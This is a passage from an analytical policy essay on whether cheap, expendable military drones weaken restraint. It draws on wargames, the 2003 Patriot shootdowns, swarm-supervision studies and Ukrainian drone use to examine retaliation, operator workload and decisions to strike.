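The strongest evidence on retaliation comes from Lin-Greenberg's *Wargame of Drones* (2022). He divided 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked in air defence or drone operations, into seven teams of three to five. Each team acted as a planning cell at a US air operations centre and had 30 minutes to prepare a response for a senior commander.

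The teams read about Dakastan, a fictional US ally in a territorial dispute with its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile had brought down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastan's airspace, and the wreckage had fallen in Katunia. In otherwise identical scenarios, four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was an MC-12 whose four crew members had died.

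| Response | Teams that lost a drone | Teams that lost a crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |
| Planned a recovery operation inside Katunia | 1 of 4, only "if easy" | 2 of 3 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 of 4 | 2 of 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 of 4 | 3 of 3 |

All four drone teams responded to the shootdown. One moved later flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the shootdown. Another planned to send fighter escorts and threatened force if it happened again. The third combined a diplomatic protest with a higher alert level and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force. Several players worried that doing nothing would invite an attack on a crewed aircraft. But one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator," and one player joked about where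 to bury the survivors.

The crewed teams were angrier and accepted more risk. Two planned to strike Katunian military sites to reduce the danger to later flights, and the third would attack any forces that obstructed the recovery of the bodies. The teams still tried to limit the damage. One rejected a proposal to destroy a whole company of missile launchers and chose a single launcher.

Seven teams are too few for precise estimates, but the split would be unlikely by chance. If three of the seven were going to recommend strikes regardless of what they had lost, the chance that those three were exactly the teams with the crewed aircraft would be only 1 in 35. This calculation assumes random assignment, which was not perfect. According to Lin-Greenberg's dissertation, four people arrived without registering and formed their own team.

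To check the result, Lin-Greenberg gave 158 US military officers a similar scenario and asked them to choose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft. This was true even when the pilot had survived. In the dissertation's version, with 78 officers, the shares favouring a show of force or an airstrike were:

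- 81% when the pilot died;
- 68% when the enemy captured the pilot;
- 53% when US forces rescued the pilot;
- 37% when the aircraft was a drone.

Officers were more supportive of a military response after the loss of a crewed aircraft whose pilot was rescued than after the loss of a drone, although nobody died in either case. Lin-Greenberg suggests that an enemy willing to fire at a person may seem more threatening than one that fires at a machine. He also considers whether officers thought the crewed aircraft was more expensive. Each group had only about 20 officers, so the difference in support may be partly due to chance.

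The wargame was designed to vary whether a crew was aboard, but the two aircraft also differed in price. An MC-12 costs about $17 million, roughly four times as much as a Predator. Price does not seem to have driven the strikes, because the teams that lost the MC-12 talked about the crew and never mentioned the financial cost.

The value of the aircraft affected how players thought about the drone. One called the Predator "a mostly disposable asset". An officer said that if they had lost an extremely sensitive aircraft, they could have sent in special forces or bombed the wreckage, but the Predator was not worth the risk. This suggests that a cheap, simple drone might provoke even less retaliation than an expensive one, but the evidence is only a few remarks by people who had been told about one type of drone.

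### How a lost drone can act as a buffer

A government that loses a drone has options it would not have if a pilot had been killed or captured. It can deny that the drone was there, or admit the loss and do nothing, since no one has died or been taken prisoner. The public is also less likely to demand revenge, which gives the government time to choose a limited response. An attack on a drone can therefore end without the wider conflict that an attack on a crewed aircraft might have caused.

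Two Turkish shootdowns in 2015 allow an unusually close comparison between the loss of a drone and the loss of a pilot. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace. Russia denied losing any aircraft and took no visible action. The next month, Turkey shot down a Russian attack jet, and a pilot died. Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria, attacked a Turkish supply convoy and imposed sanctions. Russia may have reacted more strongly partly because the jet was its second loss in two months, but the responses differed so much that the pilot's death probably mattered a great deal.

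But the buffer can also encourage the other side to shoot. CNAS's survey found that respondents were more willing to shoot down an opponent's aircraft if it was a drone, although the difference was not statistically significant in the Indian group. Lin-Greenberg found the same tendency in another wargame. Drones may therefore attract more attacks, even if each one causes less trouble.

Iran and Pakistan showed all these effects in 2017. Iran had hundreds of crewed aircraft but had rarely violated Pakistan's airspace. Once it had built up a drone fleet, it sent several drones across the border in a year. In June, Pakistan sent fighters to destroy one of them, though it had not shot down the few crewed Iranian aircraft that had crossed earlier. Iran said nothing in public, even though its officials had threatened a month earlier to strike Pakistani territory after militants based there attacked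 Iranian border forces.

Lin-Greenberg expects repeated attacks to provoke a stronger response, especially once the losses make it hard for a military to operate, and thinks states with small fleets may reach that point sooner. A force that planned to lose hundreds of drones should tolerate attacks for much longer. The slack that makes an attritable force resilient could therefore also make its government slower to retaliate.

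The experiments also used unarmed reconnaissance aircraft. If an armed drone kills people before it is shot down, its owner loses only a machine, but the other side has casualties. Nothing in the results suggests that a government would react less strongly to the deaths of its own people because a drone killed them.

### Iran in 2019 and Poland in 2025

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 surveillance drone worth $130 million. President Donald Trump stressed, "We had nobody in the drone," and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard. The United States responded with a cyberattack. Trump said on Twitter that he had called off strikes on three Iranian sites ten minutes before they were due, because the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

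The RQ-4 cost more than an F-35 fighter, so a low price cannot explain why Trump held back, though the absence of a crew probably does. The US still came close enough to retaliating that its forces were ready to strike, which suggests that losing an expensive drone can create pressure to retaliate. A government that had lost a $35,000 drone might never have prepared the strikes.

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, around 20 Russian drones entered Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Polish and Dutch fighters shot down several of them. Nobody was killed. Russia denied meaning to hit Poland and did not retaliate for its losses. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace. MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, an article about Lin-Greenberg's later book *The Remote Revolution* (2025), notes that NATO aircraft intercepted the jets but did not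 try to shoot them down.

The contrast fits the experiments, in which people fire at drones more readily and the drones' owners tolerate the loss. But it is not a clean test, because twenty drones arriving from a battlefield look more like an attack than three jets on a short flight over the sea. NATO might have treated the two groups differently even if both had carried crews.

It is also unclear whether the drones show that a low cost of loss made Russia bolder. If Russia sent them deliberately to test NATO, they support the launch argument directly. Defense News' *Hybrid air denial* (2025), an opinion article, describes a similar pattern of states using low-cost drones to test each other's airspace and disrupt air traffic without setting off a full-scale conflict. If the drones went astray because of jamming or faulty navigation, they instead support the argument's fourth step. Russia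 launched more than 400 drones that night, and even if only 5% went astray, that would be about 20 drones.

Poland asked for formal consultations with its NATO allies, which then moved more fighters and air defences to the alliance's eastern edge. No war followed, but the next Russian drones to stray across the border would meet more armed aircraft.

### More launches, less danger per launch

The number of incidents is the number of launches multiplied by the incidents per launch. Suppose four in every hundred crewed flights near a hostile border cause a serious incident, but only one in every hundred drone flights does.

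| Flights | Incidents per 100 flights | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 crewed | 4 | 4 |
| 200 by drone | 1 | 2 |
| 400 by drone | 1 | 4 |
| 1,000 by drone | 1 | 10 |

If drones cut incidents per flight to a quarter, doubling the number of flights still halves total incidents. Quadrupling flights leaves the total unchanged, and flying more than that raises it. Jevons argued that coal use had risen in the same way, because more efficient steam engines burned less coal for each task but were used so much more that total consumption grew.

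Lin-Greenberg's surveys of officers give a rough idea of how much drones affect launching and retaliation. Officers were about twice as willing to launch with drones as with crewed bombers, and a little under half as likely to want a military response to the loss of a drone as to the death of a pilot. Multiplying the two ratios gives about 0.93, so the effects nearly cancel out. This estimate is not a forecast, because the surveys used different scenarios and small samples, and an officer's preference is not the same as a government's decision.

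The estimate also leaves out opponents' greater willingness to shoot at drones. If they attacked drones twice as often as crewed aircraft, the product would rise to about 1.9, and drones would nearly double the number of military responses. Drones' lower price could have an even larger effect. The surveys measured willingness to approve a single mission, but a force that can afford ten times as many drones may fly ten times as many missions, even if its officers are no more willing to approve each one.

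The expected number of wars can fall even if incidents become more frequent. Suppose that each of the four incidents with crewed aircraft has a 5% chance of leading to war, and each of the ten drone incidents has a 1% chance. The expected number of wars falls from 0.2 to 0.1, although there are more than twice as many incidents. Lin-Greenberg's book predicts a similar pattern of "more but milder conflicts" (quoted in Schleusener's review, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*).

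The calculation treats each incident as separate, but a government may respond to the tenth incursion in a month quite differently from the first. The drones' owner may still regard its losses as trivial, but the country whose airspace they enter has no reason to find the incursions less alarming because the drones were cheap. That country may lose patience while the owner still has many drones left.

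## How many drones one person can supervise

Once a force has launched its drones, restraint depends on whether anyone can follow what they are doing. Under the restraint claim, supervision should be weak because owners care little about any one drone and because large numbers divide an operator's attention. Simple arithmetic supports the second reason. The effect of low price alone is harder to show, since pilots watch some of the cheapest drones in use all the way to the target.

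### Approving strikes, watching for mistakes and setting limits

Supervision here means having enough time and information to notice a fault and act on it. An operator watching fifty video feeds may not have time to use what they show, and even an operator with only one drone lacks information if its video freezes.

People can supervise armed drones in several ways. An operator can approve each strike before it happens, or watch drones that attack on their own and step in to stop a mistake. A commander can also set limits before launch, such as an area, a time window and a list of permitted targets, and leave the drones to work within them.

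The choice matters most when the operator is overloaded. Suppose ten drones find targets at once, each has a minute in which to strike, and the operator needs 30 seconds to make a sound decision. The operator can review only two of the strikes. If every strike needs approval, the other eight drones hold fire and some targets may escape. If the drones strike unless the operator stops them, the other eight attack without review. If the only safeguard is a set of limits set before launch, all ten attack any target that meets them.

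Requiring operators to approve each strike is therefore safest when they are overloaded, but only if they don't rush. An operator under pressure to hit all ten targets could approve one every six seconds.

Limits set in advance depend on people foreseeing what the drones will meet. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. This is slightly too strong, since a commander can still launch fewer drones or assign more operators. But an operator cannot improve a slow data link during a mission, or a screen that leaves out important details.

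### Twelve seconds for each drone

Suppose each of 50 drones needs one decision every 10 minutes. A single operator has 600 seconds to divide among them, or 12 seconds each. If a sound decision takes 30 seconds, the operator can handle at most 20 drones, and a force of 50 needs at least three operators.

Even 20 is unrealistic, because it leaves the operator no rest and assumes that requests for a decision arrive one at a time. In practice they bunch together, for instance when several drones reach the same town. If requests arrive at random, at an average rate that doesn't depend on the length of the queue, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 30 × *b* / (2 × (1 − *b*)) seconds before the operator can start on a new one, where *b* is the share of time the operator is busy.

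| Drones per operator | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 15 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 45 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 2 minutes 15 seconds |
| 19 | 95% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |

Going from 10 drones to 18 makes a drone's average wait for the supervisor nine times as long. A drone carrying supplies can circle for two minutes without much harm, but one about to attack the wrong vehicle will probably have attacked it by then.

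An operator's idle time is a form of slack in Perrow's sense. If a force uses up that time by giving each operator more drones, the spare aircraft help it absorb losses, but it becomes worse at catching mistakes because its operators have less attention to spare.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculated it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction effort is roughly the time the user spends on the robot at each turn, including time spent thinking. The formula is:

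fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

If each drone needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for 570 seconds, one person can supervise at most 20 drones, the same limit as before (fan-out = 600 / 30 = 20).

Designers can raise fan-out to 39 either by doubling the neglect time to 1,140 seconds or by halving the interaction effort to 15 seconds. For a weapon, the method matters. A clearer picture of the target might let an operator decide equally well in half the time, but a screen showing only a label and a button would save time and worsen the operator's judgement.

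Neglect time measures how well a robot performs its task, not how safe it is to ignore. The simple robot in Olsen and Goodrich's example stops when it meets a rock or a tree, so neglecting it only wastes time. They also noticed that a robot could be moving quickly towards its goal while entering a dead end, and that users often saw this before the robot detected it. An armed drone closing in on the wrong vehicle would appear equally successful by its own measure.

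The formula also leaves out decisions that arrive at the same time. Olsen and Goodrich recognised several other limits, including memory. A user with many robots has to remember what each was doing, so interaction effort rises as robots are added, which lowers the fan-out. They suggested finding the practical limit by adding robots until the team's performance stopped improving.

In *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), the two most common models overestimated fan-out, the number of robots one person can manage. The error grew as users' estimates of how long a robot could manage alone became less accurate. Users who underestimate a robot waste attention by returning to it too early, while those who overestimate it return too late, which for an armed drone could mean after the strike.

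### One commander and a hundred robots

Earlier estimates of fan-out in practice ranged from two or three people for one robot to one person for 12 to 16 robots. DARPA's OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme tried much larger numbers. In November 2021 one of its teams sent small ground robots and quadcopters through a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. On the main test days, one "swarm commander" in a virtual reality headset directed 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

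*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) concludes that one person can. The commander could order the swarm to survey a building, for example, and software would choose suitable vehicles and plan their routes, so the commander did not have to steer them. In Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm of 100 robots, study finds*, Adams compares the job to that of an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

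The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise. Workload exceeded the overload threshold in 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%.

Some periods were much busier than that average. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the team tried to launch everything at once. The estimates showed the commander overloaded for about a sixth of the first 35 minutes. The longest continuous spell of overload, later that morning, lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds. If 50 drones each needed a decision every 10 minutes, about 18 decisions would fall due in that time.

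Workload peaked when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still stuck above the launch area and whether those returning had finished their tasks or been knocked out. Diagnosing faults like these is a large part of supervision, and it was harder than issuing orders.

The result is impressive as a test of control but weaker as evidence about supervising weapons. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians and bombs, and the software looked up each tag in a list, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a missile launcher or a fuel lorry. Adams and colleagues accept that less reliable recognition might increase the workload. They could not track the commanders' eyes inside the headset, so they estimated visual workload from average values in a model of someone supervising a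 single aircraft. They measured the commanders' overall workload but not the share of mistakes they caught.

One commander recalled continuing to give orders while "flying blind" when the radio network fell behind and the positions on the display were half a minute or more out of date. Another time, the commander had to launch only simulated quadcopters, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety staff. Picking out vehicles individually left the commander feeling "red lined". This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that one person's ability to supervise a hundred drones may depend on mistakes being harmless.

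### When the swarm shrinks and grows

A force that expects losses must also cope with a changing number of drones in the air. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewer had to report its colour and rate the mental effort from 1 to 7.

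When a swarm shrank by two drones, people generally found it at least as tiring to supervise as a swarm that had been the smaller size from the start. When a swarm grew by eight or more, they became less accurate. Losing a few drones may therefore give operators little immediate relief, while adding many replacements at once could make them more likely to miss something. If so, commanders should send in spares a few at a time.

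The effects were modest, and the task was artificial. Hunt and colleagues recruited members of the public online. They point out that software could often flag a missing drone automatically. They also doubt that there is a universal limit to how many drones one person can manage, because the number depends on the task, the controls and the drones' behaviour.

### The people behind a swarm

The OFFSET commander also had help from team members who changed batteries, watched for danger on the ground and ran the software that passed on the commander's orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme that ended up with five roles: a commander, an operator, an engineer who monitored the robots' condition, a field operations officer and field support staff.

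Anthony King, a professor of defence and security studies at the University of Exeter, argues that many scholars overestimate what autonomous swarms can do, underestimate how much they rely on other weapons, and wrongly assume that they favour the attacker. In his view, swarms will still need people and will fight as part of a larger force.

If King is right, fears of swarms roaming the battlefield without human involvement are premature. But a swarm can need people who don't supervise it. A technician who changes a battery is essential to the mission but may not know what the drone is about to attack. A swarm could require dozens of staff and still have only one person checking its targets.

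### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Even with enough time to decide, people can accept whatever a computer recommends, a tendency known as automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) links this concern to militaries' growing use of artificial intelligence to support decisions, including by the United States in its war against Iran.

The best-known military example involves the Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly jets. The system had classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) reports that the shootdowns, in late March and early April, killed two British airmen and one American.

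The crews could intervene. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes the manufacturer, Raytheon, as saying that a human could override the Patriot's "automated operations". In 2004 researchers from the Army Research Laboratory began a review at the request of Major General Michael Vane, the head of air defence artillery. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, he was worried about the crews' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation".

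Giving people more authority did not solve the problem. Breaking Defense reports that the Army had already introduced measures meant to put humans firmly in control when a Patriot shot down the F/A-18. It quotes John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years' experience of the system, as concluding that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security, attributes the shootdowns to a mix of human and machine failures. *Machine Failing* puts more emphasis on how the Army and its contractors developed the software. These explanations are compatible, because a crew most needs to question the computer when its software is wrong.

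Part of the difficulty was that friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings cites figures from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, of nine missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties. The Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, or about 1 for every 20,000 sorties. Those two shootdowns were still 18% of the Patriots' engagements, because they fired on only 11 targets.

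Drones that search for rare targets have the same problem. Suppose ten missile launchers are hidden among 40,000 civilian vehicles, and the software finds all ten but mistakes one civilian vehicle in 4,000 for a launcher. It will then propose 20 targets, half of them wrong. An operator who trusted the software because it was right about 99.98% of civilian vehicles would approve ten strikes on civilian vehicles.

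Training and procedure can reduce automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the Patriot with the Navy's Aegis ship defence system. It concludes that organisations can use the same technology quite differently, and that efforts to limit the bias can succeed, though mishaps remain possible. The Vincennes was equipped with Aegis when it shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988.

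The Patriot cases also show that effective supervision depends on more than the time available for each drone. Giving an operator 30 seconds per drone instead of 12 helps only if the operator can use the extra time to check the computer's conclusion against other evidence, such as a clear picture of the target.

### Drone crews in Ukraine

Most drones in Ukraine still get much more human attention than these experiments might suggest. A small attack drone usually has a crew of two to four, including a pilot, someone who prepares the drone and its explosive, and often a navigator. Crew members therefore typically outnumber the drones they have in the air.

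Large raids do not necessarily involve one person controlling many drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shahed drones. Many Shaheds fly to coordinates entered before launch, so the only human control over them may be the limits set in advance.

By 2026, some Ukrainian units had nevertheless begun to give one person several drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes how Lasar's Group, a drone unit, put a single pilot in charge of a whole raid to save manpower. Such reports need careful reading, however. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that one operator uses to assign targets to drone crews. The app speeds up coordination, but each drone still has a crew.

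*Multi-drone control* (2026), published by the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine on 6 November, gives the clearest official account. An operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes for a group of drones that take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation. The operator can switch between them with a click and takes manual control only in the last few minutes. The Da Vinci Wolves battalion, an early user, doubled its cargo deliveries within a month. The ministry was still working to expand the technology, so although some operators already controlled several drones, the practice was probably far from standard.

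One person can supervise several drones if their launches are staggered. If each flight takes 20 minutes and the operator flies the last four minutes by hand, one person can handle five drones that arrive four minutes apart. If all five arrived together, the last would have to wait 16 minutes. A cargo drone might be able to land or turn back, but a bomber over a defended target would probably be lost.

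### How jamming encourages autonomy

Jamming gives armies another reason to hand control to software. It tends to be worst near the target, where defenders have their jammers, so a pilot may lose the video feed in the last seconds of an attack. With what developers call last-mile targeting, the pilot chooses a target while the link still works, and software steers the drone the rest of the way.

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) rightly distinguishes drones that complete a strike after losing their link from swarms and from weapons that are autonomous throughout an attack. A person has judged the target before the link fails, but nobody can call off the strike if an ambulance then pulls up beside it.

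In the Ukrainian cargo system, software flies the long, uneventful part of the journey and a person takes over for the end, when a mistake would matter most. Last-mile targeting is also partly autonomous, but software takes over from the person at that stage.

A drone can avoid radio jamming without autonomy by trailing a thin fibre-optic cable that carries its video and commands. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that fibre-optic drones rose from about a fifth to 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard. The cable lets a pilot watch and steer until impact, but it does not save labour, because someone still has to fly each drone.

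### Price, numbers, jamming and labour

These pressures usually arrive together, so it is easy to blame low prices for all of them.

| Pressure | Effect on supervision | Would it also apply to expensive drones? |
|---|---|---|
| Low price | Owners have less reason to watch over the aircraft itself | No |
| Large numbers | Each operator has less attention for each drone | Yes, if a force could afford enough of them |
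| Jamming | The operator cannot see the target or stop the attack | Yes |
| Shortage of people | Commanders give each operator more drones | Yes |

Twenty drones require the same number of decisions whether they cost $35,000 or $5 million each. The cheaper ones would be less well supervised only if owners watched expensive drones more closely to avoid losing them, and if that extra attention also helped prevent wrong strikes. This is plausible, because an operator carefully following a valuable aircraft may also notice that it has turned towards a friendly convoy.

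Some evidence suggests that a low price changes attitudes. Chávez and Swed (2026), writing for the US Army War College's War Room, report that some users treat simple drones as ammunition, leaving them behind like spent casings. They warn armies that operators will be afraid to use squad drones that are too expensive, but that small units may become "reckless or flippant" if replacements seem guaranteed. However, their concern is mainly with wasted drones, which is a different problem from careless choice of targets.

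Ukraine's small attack drones and the Patriot suggest that a weapon's price does not simply determine how closely people supervise it. The drones are among the cheapest guided weapons in the war, yet most have a pilot who watches the target until impact or until the link fails. The Patriot is one of the most expensive air defence systems in the world, and its crews trusted it too much. The design of the controls and the time available seem to matter more than the price.

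A shortage of people explains more of the move towards one operator for several drones than the drones' low price does. Lasar's Group made the change because it was short of people. *'We don't have infantry'* (Livingstone, 2026) describes a front line that machines increasingly hold because Russia has more soldiers. If Ukraine had plenty of pilots, it might well keep one for every bomber, even with bombers as cheap as they are now.

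Operators are also much harder to replace than drones, so a force with thousands of attritable aircraft can still depend on a small group of people whose loss it cannot easily absorb. Chávez and Swed note that by the summer of 2022, Russian units on the defensive had made Ukrainian drone operators their top target.

### Spending the savings on supervisors

In a war where drones fly every day, supervising a drone costs little compared with the drone itself, except for the least expensive models. If an operator costs $150,000 a year and works 2,000 hours, each hour of supervision costs $75. Giving each of a hundred LUCAS drones its own operator for an hour would cost $7,500, while the drones would cost $3.5 million.

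Operators' time makes up more of the total cost as drones get cheaper. The least expensive aircraft in the OFFSET swarm cost about $750. An hour of one operator's time would add 10% to the cost of using it once, and a crew of three would add 30%. Giving each operator more drones then becomes an obvious saving. This is probably the main way a low price by itself weakens supervision.

A force that rarely fights also has to pay operators while they wait. Suppose it replaces one $10 million jet with a hundred LUCAS drones and saves $6.5 million. If each operator handles ten drones, the force needs ten operators, who together cost $1.5 million a year, and the savings last a little over four years. If each drone has its own operator, the operators cost $15 million a year and the savings run out in about five months. A reserve of part-time operators would cost less, but they would have less practice.

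Money also cannot quickly produce trained people or a working radio link. Without that link, even a hundred operators cannot supervise any drones. Doubling the number of people who check the same strike does not double the protection, since each may rely on the others to find the mistake.

The US armed forces have barely begun to create a workforce of swarm operators. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* noted in 2023 that the military had no occupational specialty for them, and predicted that the role would draw on several existing jobs, including that of the soldier who flies a single drone. The team preparing the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command has made creating robotics career fields one of its first tasks.

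## Holding fire when the drone is expendable

An operator with enough time for each decision and a clear view of the target still has to choose whether to strike. Expendability makes striking easier, because the owner has already accepted losing the drone, but it also makes holding fire easier, because no crew is in danger and another drone can return later.

### A rule for when to strike

A simple model helps to compare these effects. It is only an illustration with invented values, and it describes incentives, not what the law allows. It uses five quantities:

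- *p*, the chance that the target is lawful;
- *V*, the value of a correct strike;
- *H*, the harm done by a wrong one;
- *r*, the value of recovering the drone, if striking would destroy it;
- *w*, the value of being able to strike later.

On average, striking is worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*H*, and holding fire is worth *r* + *w*. The operator should therefore strike only if:

*p* > (*H* + *r* + *w*) / (*V* + *H*)

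Suppose a correct strike is worth 10 and a wrong one does 90 worth of harm.

| Drone | *r* | *w* | How sure the operator must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable, worth 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.95 |
| One-way | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| One-way, with a later chance worth 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.96 |

Without a later chance, the operator of a one-way drone would accept a 10% risk of hitting the wrong target, compared with 5% for an operator who would lose a drone worth 5. This difference illustrates the restraint claim. With a good second chance, the one-way drone's operator would accept only a 4% risk, which more than cancels the difference.

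The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a paper for international talks on autonomous weapons, argues that good tactics and protecting civilians go together, partly because indiscriminate force wastes "scarce resources". This suggests that a weapon's value can affect restraint in practice. That reason for restraint is much weaker once weapons are no longer scarce.

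How much an operator or commander cares about harm makes a bigger difference. The next table repeats the calculation with lower values of *H*.

| Weight given to a wrong strike | Reusable drone worth 5 | One-way drone | One-way drone with a later chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.60 |

Cheap drones should weaken restraint most in forces that already have little. The drone's value changes the threshold by fifty percentage points for a force that gives no weight to wrong strikes, because the prospect of wasting a drone is its only reason to hesitate, but by only five points for a careful force.

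If a drone can release a grenade and fly home, its value doesn't affect the decision to strike. The owner gets the drone back either way, so the threshold for striking is about 0.90 however much the drone cost. The operator of this kind of attritable drone has no more reason to hold fire than the operator of a one-way drone.

### Second chances

In this model, a later opportunity is worth about 6 if there is a 60% chance that someone will find the target still there and confirm that it is lawful. Spare drones raise that chance. For example, a second drone can take over if the first runs low on power while its operator is still unsure about a parked lorry. The slack that helps a force absorb losses can therefore also help it hold fire on a doubtful target.

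That benefit disappears if the target is about to drive into a tunnel, if no other drone can arrive in time, or if the drone's battery is running out and it has no replacement. Commanders who launch every drone at once may have none left for a second look, and an overloaded operator may never take one.

In the first table, an operator must still be 90% sure that the target is lawful, even when a one-way drone has only a minute of power left. The operator may feel that the choice is between striking something and wasting the drone. Running out of power removes a reason to wait, but it does not make the target any more likely to be lawful.

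Bringing an armed drone home could even be worse than losing it. If landing it put its crew at a risk worth 2, *r* would be −2 and the threshold would fall to 0.88. A drone that could safely disarm itself would remove that pressure to strike.

### Arkin's case for machines that can wait

Soldiers sometimes shoot too soon because they are afraid. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots need not do so, because a robot does not have to protect itself when it is unsure what it is looking at. It can wait for better evidence, and a commander can sacrifice it if the target turns out to be hostile.

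Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint, and the soldier on duty cannot tell whether the driver is a bomber or a frightened parent. If waiting exposes the soldier to a risk valued at 40, that 40 is subtracted from the 90 counted against firing. With no later chance to shoot, the threshold for firing falls from 0.90 to (90 − 40) / 100, or 0.50. If a robot worth 5 replaces the soldier, the risk of waiting is valued at no more than 5, so the threshold is at least 0.85. If the robot is so cheap that its loss hardly counts, the threshold returns to about 0.90.

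A low price therefore makes it easier to strike when the strike will destroy the drone, but easier to wait when waiting exposes the drone to enemy fire. The operator of an expensive jet circling near air defences has a reason to hurry that the operator of a $35,000 drone does not.

Most of the improvement at the checkpoint comes from removing the soldier, as it did in the experiments on launching. Replacing the soldier with a robot worth 5 raises the threshold by 35 percentage points, and making the robot almost worthless raises it by only another 5 points.

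Arkin also thought that robots would avoid anger and panic. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about 10% reported mistreating noncombatants and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Ethical violations were more common among those who had lost a teammate. Arkin listed heavy losses among the possible causes of war crimes because they can lead troops to seek revenge. A force that loses machines instead of friends should have less to avenge, and the claim that tolerated losses weaken restraint leaves out this advantage.

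The 2018 US paper makes a more modest version of the argument, which does not require robots to choose targets. It says robots can scout ahead of a patrol and keep soldiers further from the enemy, which gives the soldiers room for "tactical patience" before they return fire.

### Objections to Arkin's argument

Fear is only one reason people kill civilians. Arkin lists others, including revenge, punishment, profit and the recklessness of shooting at anything that moves. He argued that these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence and that nobody needs to build them in. That may be true of a machine designed in good faith, but a government that wanted to terrorise a town could write that aim into the machine's targeting rules, and the machine could carry them out without feeling hatred.

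Waiting also helps only if the extra time reveals something useful. Arkin acknowledged that engineers still had to find reliable ways to distinguish combatants from noncombatants and to turn the laws of war into rules a machine could apply. Software recognises objects far better now than when he wrote, but another minute of video may still not show whether a man carrying a long object is a fighter or a farmer.

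Other people may be in danger even when the drone's operator is not. If the drone is protecting a platoon under fire, every minute of delay could get soldiers killed. Waiting is then as risky as it was for the soldier at the checkpoint, however cheap the drone is.

*Robots and Respect* considers the objection that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves. It finds the theory behind this objection weaker than some critics claim, but still strong enough to support a ban. If so, showing that a machine can hold fire would not be enough to justify letting it decide whom to kill.

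Arkin's point about self-preservation applies equally to remotely piloted drones, because their pilots are also safer than a soldier at a checkpoint. He was less hopeful about these pilots because he feared that distance would lead to "numbed killing". Their record helps test whether safety and a clear view are enough to produce restraint.

### What drone pilots did in Kherson

Kherson is a Ukrainian city on the right bank of the Dnipro River. Russian troops withdrew to the opposite bank in November 2022, and both armies have since attacked across the river. From the summer of 2024, Russian pilots regularly attacked people in the city and nearby villages with small drones. *Killzone* (2025), a study of the area by the human rights group Truth Hounds, notes that fighting there is generally less intense than elsewhere on the front, so heavy combat is a poor explanation for these attacks.

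Two UN bodies investigated the attacks. One of them, the UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine, published *Deadly Drones* (2025), which covers February 2022 to April 2025. The monitors visited front-line areas, interviewed survivors, witnesses and medical staff, and established the locations of more than 100 videos from Russian drones in the Kherson region. They verified that short-range drones had killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 nationwide. Russian attacks on Ukrainian-held territory caused 89% of these casualties.

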